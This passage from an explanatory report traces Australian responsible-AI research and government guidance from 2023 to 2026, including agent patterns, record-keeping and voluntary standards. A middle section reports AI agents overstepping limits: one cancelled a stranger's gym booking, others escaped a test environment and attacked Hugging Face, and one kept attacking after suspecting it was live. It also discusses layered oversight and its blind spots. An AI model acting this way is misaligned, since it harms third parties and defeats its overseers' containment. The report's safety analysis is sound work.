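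The patterns cover an agent's work from request to action. A "passive goal creator" combines the user's request with information from memory to work out what the user wants. Plan generators break the goal into steps, producing either one path or several to compare. Three "reflection" patterns get feedback on the plan from the agent itself, another agent or model, or a person. Other patterns let agents cooperate by voting, debating or taking different roles, or help agents find and connect to tools.

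Checking the plan matters because small errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a task has 20 independent steps, it completes the task correctly only 36% of the time. For the gym agent, human reflection looks like the most useful pattern, because Andrew would have seen "cancel the first person's place" before it happened and could have said no. Self-reflection might not have helped, since the agent had not identified a problem with the idea.

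Liu and colleagues list the benefits and drawbacks of each pattern and provide a decision model for choosing between patterns. Their evidence is a list of known uses, which has the same limits as the evidence in the first catalogue.

The purpose of record-keeping is to establish what happened and who was responsible. Dong, Lu and Zhu argue in *AgentOps* (2024) that this is harder with agents because they choose their own steps, vary from run to run and change over time. Responsibility may also be spread across the owner, the model's developer and the suppliers of several tools.

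Dong and colleagues searched GitHub and Google for tools that record what agents do. They report finding 17, but list only 16. Only four of the 16 were specifically for agents, and the rest were for language-model applications in general. In a comparison of 15 tools, all offered monitoring and step-by-step tracing, but only seven collected user feedback and six had guardrails. The researchers found that most tools focused on the language model and its prompts, with little support for recording goals, plans and tool use.

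Dong and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of what to record, which *AgentTrace* (2026) summarises as nested records of an agent's reasoning, planning, workflow, tasks, tool use and calls to the model. An investigator could start from the cancelled place at the gym, find the command that cancelled it, and work back through the plan to the original request. Dong and colleagues did not test whether this helps people find faults faster. Two years later, *Agent System Operations* (2026) found that such tools were still mainly for monitoring and called for more help with diagnosing and fixing failures.

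A record also doesn't stop anything by itself. Andrew's agent told him openly what it had done, but the stranger had already lost the place.

### The Adelaide centre and international work

Some of this research is now based at the Responsible AI Research Centre, which launched in December 2024 with an initial A$20 million. CSIRO and Adelaide University run it in partnership with the South Australian Government. According to Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre*, the centre aims to combine CSIRO's software engineering with the university's machine learning. Zhu is on its leadership team.

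The centre has four themes: misinformation, safe AI in the physical world, evaluation for safety, and AI that understands cause and effect. Lu and Dino Sejdinovic are the named researchers for the evaluation theme, which aims for AI that detects when it lacks the knowledge to act safely and then requests more data or human help. This work focuses more on the model itself than the group's earlier work did. A gym agent that could distinguish a user's known wishes from its own guesses about them would need fewer checks around it.

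Zhu also represents Australia on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. He and his colleagues are working with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

### How much should depend on the model?

On 17 August 2026, a week after the gym story broke, Zhu argued that alignment, or getting an AI system to do what people intend, "cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy". His CSIRO article, *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026), discusses the gym agent and two more serious incidents.

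In the first, OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment during a cyber security test, reached the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold the answers. In the second, Anthropic told agents that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly given them access to real systems. One model noticed signs that it was on the open internet, reasoned that this could still be part of the exercise, and kept attacking.

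Zhu thinks more rules would be of limited help, because nobody can predict every route a capable agent will find, and an agent must also understand when a rule applies. Safeguards can also fail to account for context. When Hugging Face tried to use AI models to analyse the attack, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed one possible solution, Scientist AI, which would pursue no goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail by predicting the consequences of an agent's proposed actions. Zhu likes the idea of inspecting plans because the problem with "cancel somebody else's booking" is much easier to spot than to foresee. But the supervisor can also be wrong, so in CSIRO's *AI Alignment* he proposes combining AI supervisors with software rules, cyber security controls, monitoring, reversible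 actions and human approval for critical steps. He also wants organisations and countries to be able to control the supervision themselves instead of having to leave it to an overseas AI company.

The alternative is to put more effort into the model's own values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this approach in a talk on giving AIs safe motivations, which examines the options an AI has and how it evaluates them. The case for this approach is stronger than Zhu's article suggests. A decent person who found the gym's flaw would not have used it against a stranger, even without a rule about waitlists. Good values can guide an AI in situations that no designer listed, which Zhu says rules don't cover.

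The two larger incidents Zhu discusses also count against relying on the surrounding system. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, and Anthropic's evaluation gave its agents access they should never have had. In both cases the outer safeguards failed first, leaving the model's judgement as the only safeguard.

Layers also protect less than they seem to if they share weaknesses. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in 1,000. But if half of each check's misses come from a shared blind spot, about one in 20 gets through. Two AI supervisors with similar training could easily share a blind spot. Zhu's mix of software rules, people and AI should do better than three AI models, but human approval depends on selecting which steps are critical enough to show to a person, and the model may well make that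 selection.

Even so, Zhu is right about what most organisations can do now. The team behind the tax assistant used a company's model over the internet and couldn't change it, so it could only improve the system around the model. It is also hard to prove that a model has good values in every situation, but a programmer can check in an afternoon whether one customer can cancel another's booking. That check helps protect against both badly behaved agents and dishonest people.

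The balance between model training and outside safeguards may change as models improve. In their 2023 architecture, Lu and colleagues expected foundation models to absorb most of the components around them eventually, although one of the futures they described kept continuous risk assessment outside the model. If safeguards move into the model, safety will depend more on its training. Researchers could measure how much more by running agents on the same booking site with different models, switching the safeguards off one at a time, and counting how many other people lose their places. The group's architecture, evaluation framework and agent patterns would help in designing that experiment, but none of those papers includes one like it.

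## The Centre's guidance before and after it left CSIRO, 2023 to 2026

Few businesses will read a reference architecture or a catalogue of agent patterns. If Data61's research reached them, it was probably through the National AI Centre, which writes free guidance for both managers and technical staff. Data61 helped with some of that guidance, but other organisations wrote much of it.

### Inside CSIRO, to June 2024

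While it was part of CSIRO, the Centre built up the Responsible AI Network, a group of partner organisations that included the Australian Institute of Company Directors, the consumer group Choice and The Ethics Centre. It also ran the think tank that Slatyer led. Zhu was a member, so he could put his ideas to the Centre directly, but this doesn't show which of them the Centre used.

In 2023 the Centre and Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, released a report on responsible AI practices. The report matched practices to the AI Ethics Principles and listed tools for each one, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024). Gradient Institute wrote in its announcement, *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI*, that the report was needed because high-level principles often don't directly help the people who build or oversee AI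 systems. Lu and colleagues had the same complaint, but so did much of the field. The announcement mentions CSIRO only as the Centre's host.

In January 2024 the government committed to developing a national standard with industry, and the Centre then held roundtables with the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney.

### The move and the 2024 standard

The Centre moved from CSIRO to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 1 July 2024 (CSIRO, *The National AI Centre has moved*). The 2024–25 federal budget had provided A$21.6 million over four years for a reshaped Centre and an AI advisory body in the department. After the move, Data61 contributed to the Centre's work from outside.

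The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* on 5 September 2024, nine weeks after the Centre left CSIRO. Much of the preparation must therefore have taken place before the move.

The standard has ten voluntary guardrails. Organisations should:

1. make someone accountable for AI and plan for compliance with the law
2. manage risks
3. protect systems and govern data
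4. test systems, then monitor them in use
5. keep human control
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI
7. let affected people challenge its use
8. share information with suppliers and customers
9. keep records
10. consult the people affected, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

The first version focused on deployers, because most Australian businesses use AI that someone else developed. It included advice on buying AI, such as agreeing in advance with the supplier on how to handle disputed decisions.

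The acknowledgements divide contributors into three groups. Members of the Responsible AI Network guided the consultation, and bodies such as the consumer regulator and the eSafety Commissioner reviewed the draft. The third group, which included Data61, the Human Technology Institute and Gradient Institute, contributed expertise to "the creation and development of the standard". This is good evidence that Data61 took part, but the Centre didn't name any Data61 researchers or say which sections they worked on.

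### The 2025 guidance

The Centre started on a new version of its guidance in late 2024. Businesses wanted something shorter and easier to act on, and the Centre had promised to cover developers too. It published *Guidance for AI Adoption* on 21 October 2025, replacing the ten guardrails with six practices.

| 2025 practice | Example of what an organisation should do | Closest 2024 guardrails |
|---|---|---|
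| Decide who is accountable | Name a person responsible for every AI system | 1 |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Give affected people a way to complain and appeal | 7, 10 |
| Measure and manage risks | Reassess risks whenever the system or its use changes significantly | 2 |
| Share essential information | Keep a register of AI systems | 6, 8, 9 |
| Test and monitor | Set pass marks before release and track performance afterwards | 3, 4 |
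| Maintain human control | Train staff to know when to step in | 5 |

The guidance has two versions, a short one for smaller organisations and beginners (*Foundations*) and a detailed one for governance and technical staff (*Implementation practices*). In its acknowledgements, the National AI Centre credits Gradient Institute as co-developer of *Foundations* and its templates. Gradient Institute says the Centre engaged it in July 2025. More than 160 organisations took part in consultations on *Implementation practices*. The Centre again thanked Data61, the Human Technology Institute and Gradient Institute for their expertise.

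In CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*, Data61's Privacy Technology Group says it led development of sections 4.2 and 4.4. Section 4.2 covers transparency and explainability. Its recommendations include having a policy for telling people when an organisation uses AI and choosing, where possible, systems that are easier to explain.

Section 4.4, on AI-generated content, has a single clause, which refers readers to a then-unpublished guide, *Being clear about AI-generated content*. The privacy group doesn't mention working on that guide. Businesses had asked for help with this subject, particularly with watermarks, which are embedded in a file to show where it came from. The section may once have been longer. The National AI Centre's table matching old clauses to new ones includes several that don't exist, such as 4.5.1 and 4.6.1, which suggests that the numbering changed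 late.

The privacy group was also a different team from the one that wrote the Pattern Catalogue. The group belonged to Data61, which Zhu headed from 2025, but its account doesn't mention Zhu or Lu or cite any of their papers. Its work is evidence that Data61 influenced the guidance, but only weak evidence that the catalogue did.

In May 2026 the government launched AI.gov.au, where the Centre reissued the guidance, still dated October 2025. The Centre's *Recognising our contributors* again credits Data61 with a "significant contribution". The department now labels the 2024 standard "no longer in use" and directs readers to the Centre's six practices, now called the Essential AI Practices.

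### How strong is the evidence of influence?

The best evidence that Data61 shaped a document is a Data61 researcher named as an author or contributor. A citation of Data61's work is weaker evidence, because a document can cite a paper for a single phrase. Similar content is the weakest, because two groups can get the same idea from a third.

| Document | Main writers | Named contribution from Data61 | Citations of Data61 research |
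|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 practices report | Gradient Institute and the Centre | None in the announcement | Not established |
| 2024 standard | The Centre | Thanked as one of three expert partners | Two definitions |
| 2025 *Foundations* | Gradient Institute and the Centre | None specific to this version | Not established |
| 2025 *Implementation practices* | The Centre | Thanked again; led sections 4.2 and 4.4, by its own account | Three definitions |

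The 2024 standard's notes refer mostly to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists 16 sources for the standard online. None is a Data61 paper, but the list includes the AI Ethics Principles, which followed Data61's research in 2019.

However, the standard's separate glossary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions*, credits its definitions of "responsible AI" and "generative AI" to "Qinghua et al.", almost certainly a citation of Qinghua Lu by first name. The glossary also defines "evaluation" without giving a source. The 2025 guidance gives nearly the same definition and credits it to Xia and Zhu's evaluation framework.

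The 2024 standard used Data61's work at least once without crediting it, and may have done so elsewhere. But definitions are a modest contribution, because a company can adopt Data61's definition of evaluation and still test its systems badly.

### Tracing the AI inventory

An AI inventory, or register, lists the AI systems an organisation uses, with key facts about each. It is a useful test of influence because the 2024 standard cites sources for it.

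The closest idea to an inventory in the Pattern Catalogue is the "bill of materials", a record of the components in a single AI system and where each came from. The group's 2023 architecture has a similar register. An inventory instead lists all of an organisation's AI systems. The bank would need an inventory to find out that it had three loan models, and bills of materials to find out that two of them used the same faulty dataset.

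Under clause 9.1.1 of the 2024 standard, organisations should keep an organisation-wide inventory of their AI systems, with 11 kinds of information on each. These include the people accountable, the system's purpose and limits, its datasets, test results, risks and review dates. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources cites two sources for this clause, clause 7.5.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's GOVERN 1.6, and neither is from Data61. GOVERN 1.6 is the better match because it specifically covers inventories of AI systems, while clause 7.5.1 is a general requirement to keep documents.

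The National AI Centre's matching table links clause 9.1.1 to clause 4.1.1 of the 2025 guidance, which also has 11 items. The new clause covers models as well as systems. It drops "technical specifications" and adds the origin of a model or system, any fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and updates.

That addition looks like something from a bill of materials, but it could also have come from the decision to cover developers, who need to know which model they started with. Gradient Institute co-developed the register template, which is probably the version most small businesses will use.

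NIST's framework is therefore the most likely source of the inventory, while ISO/IEC 42001 supports record-keeping in general. Data61 may have suggested some of the items, since it helped develop both documents, but nothing published shows that it did. Other practices could well have come from ISO/IEC 42001 rather than Data61, because the 2024 standard cites ISO/IEC 42001 for most of its clauses. Some ideas could have reached the Centre both directly from NIST and through Data61, whose researchers drew on NIST's framework for their Question Bank.

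### What organisations do in practice

The market research firm Fifth Quadrant runs the main survey of responsible AI in Australian organisations, and the Centre sponsors it. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people with influence over AI strategy online in April and May 2025. All worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that used AI or were introducing it.

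About a third of the organisations were using the 2024 standard roughly eight months after its release. A similar share used the ISO standard for AI management, and 46% used the AI Ethics Principles. The average score was 43 out of 100, one point lower than in 2024, and 12% of organisations were in the top group, up from 8%.

The scoring gives generous credit for plans. An organisation gets two points for each of 45 practices it has implemented and one point for each it plans to implement. An organisation that had implemented none of the practices but planned to implement them all would score 50, enough to put it in the second-highest group, "Implementing".

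The survey also found that organisations thought they were doing better than they were:

| Area | Highly confident in own performance | Had implemented a related practice |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Explaining decisions and letting people contest them | 57% | 30% |
| Regular testing | 54% | 34% |
| Keeping structured records | 52% | 32% |

The size of each gap depends on which practice goes in the last column. Fifth Quadrant compared confidence in human oversight with special controls for self-learning or autonomous systems. Using a more ordinary practice, letting a person intervene in critical decisions, would cut the gap from 35 points to 21, because 37% of organisations had it in place. Fifth Quadrant reported a smaller gap for record-keeping, only 10 points, because it used other practices, including documentation of how a system was developed. The 32% in the table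 is for records of AI use, which are closer to an inventory.

The Centre's 2025 guidance gives another version of the gap, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about their ethical performance but only 29% had implemented relevant practices. The Centre attributes these figures to the 2025 Index, but Fifth Quadrant had published them in the 2024 edition. The equivalent 2025 figures are 80% and 29%, so the gap had not narrowed and the mistake makes little difference to the argument.

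Fifth Quadrant later put the survey online as a self-assessment tool, and nearly 250 organisations completed it. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* takes their average score of 44 as confirmation of the earlier 43. This is weak confirmation, because these organisations chose to take part and their scores were more spread out. Of these organisations, 31% were in the lowest category and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the 2025 survey. Only 20% had robust processes for detecting new risks and unintended effects in live systems.

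These figures don't show whether the Centre's guidance made AI safer. Organisations that used more standards also scored higher, but they tended to be larger and to have used AI for longer.

### Should the guidance be voluntary?

Voluntary guidance can change faster than law, which can take years to amend. The Centre replaced the 2024 standard after 13 months. Guidance also lets a shop with a stock-ordering tool do less than a bank with a loan model, and helps companies that want to act responsibly but don't know how. Of the organisations in the 2025 Index that used AI standards or guidelines, 52% said these had made them more efficient and reduced risk, although they were judging their own decisions.

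Existing law also applies to AI. The 2024 standard describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal held Air Canada responsible. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says Australian customers have similar protections.

A careless company can ignore voluntary guidance. Someone refused a loan doesn't choose whether the bank follows it, and may never learn that a model made the decision. Suing is also expensive, and it comes after the harm.

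In the 2025 Index, 67% of organisations used AI from outside vendors, but only 21% had checked a vendor's performance claims when planning to use a model they couldn't fully inspect. Under the guidance, a small business should ask its supplier for test methods and results. A large overseas supplier can refuse unless a law requires it to answer, and the business may have no better alternative.

The 2024 standard was partly meant to prepare companies for a possible law on high-risk uses of AI. Its first nine guardrails closely matched the mandatory ones the government was considering, so companies that adopted them could get an early start on compliance. The 2025 guidance gives different reasons for adoption, such as customer trust and confidence in using AI. In December 2025 the government decided in its National AI Plan to rely mainly on existing laws, which removed one of the better commercial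 reasons for following the guidance.

Voluntary guidance seems adequate for low-risk uses, where a mistake does little harm and most of it falls on the company. The case for binding rules is much stronger for loans, hiring and other decisions where the harm falls on someone else.

The National AI Centre's guidance covers only the responsibilities of organisations, so it also leaves out some people who now use powerful AI. It would not have covered Andrew, who was using his gym agent for himself, and it was not written for the company behind the booking software.

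### The institutions in 2026

According to the union, Data61 has lost about 120 staff. In 2026 CSIRO merged Data61 with its manufacturing unit to form CSIRO Technology. The Centre will therefore have to get this kind of help from a reorganised unit with fewer of the people who worked on the earlier documents.

The government also announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025 to test advanced AI and monitor its risks. The Office of AI followed in July 2026. Its tasks include coordinating planned national standards for large data centres and AI training. National Cabinet, the meeting of federal, state and territory leaders, was to consider these standards before any legislation. In a blog post on these plans, Sibenco points out that they don't amount to comprehensive rules for all developers, deployers or high-risk uses. It describes the Centre's six practices as still the main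 benchmark for responsible AI governance in Australia.

Proposals for safety mandates followed in November 2026. If they become law, companies that already keep an inventory and test records should find it easier to comply.
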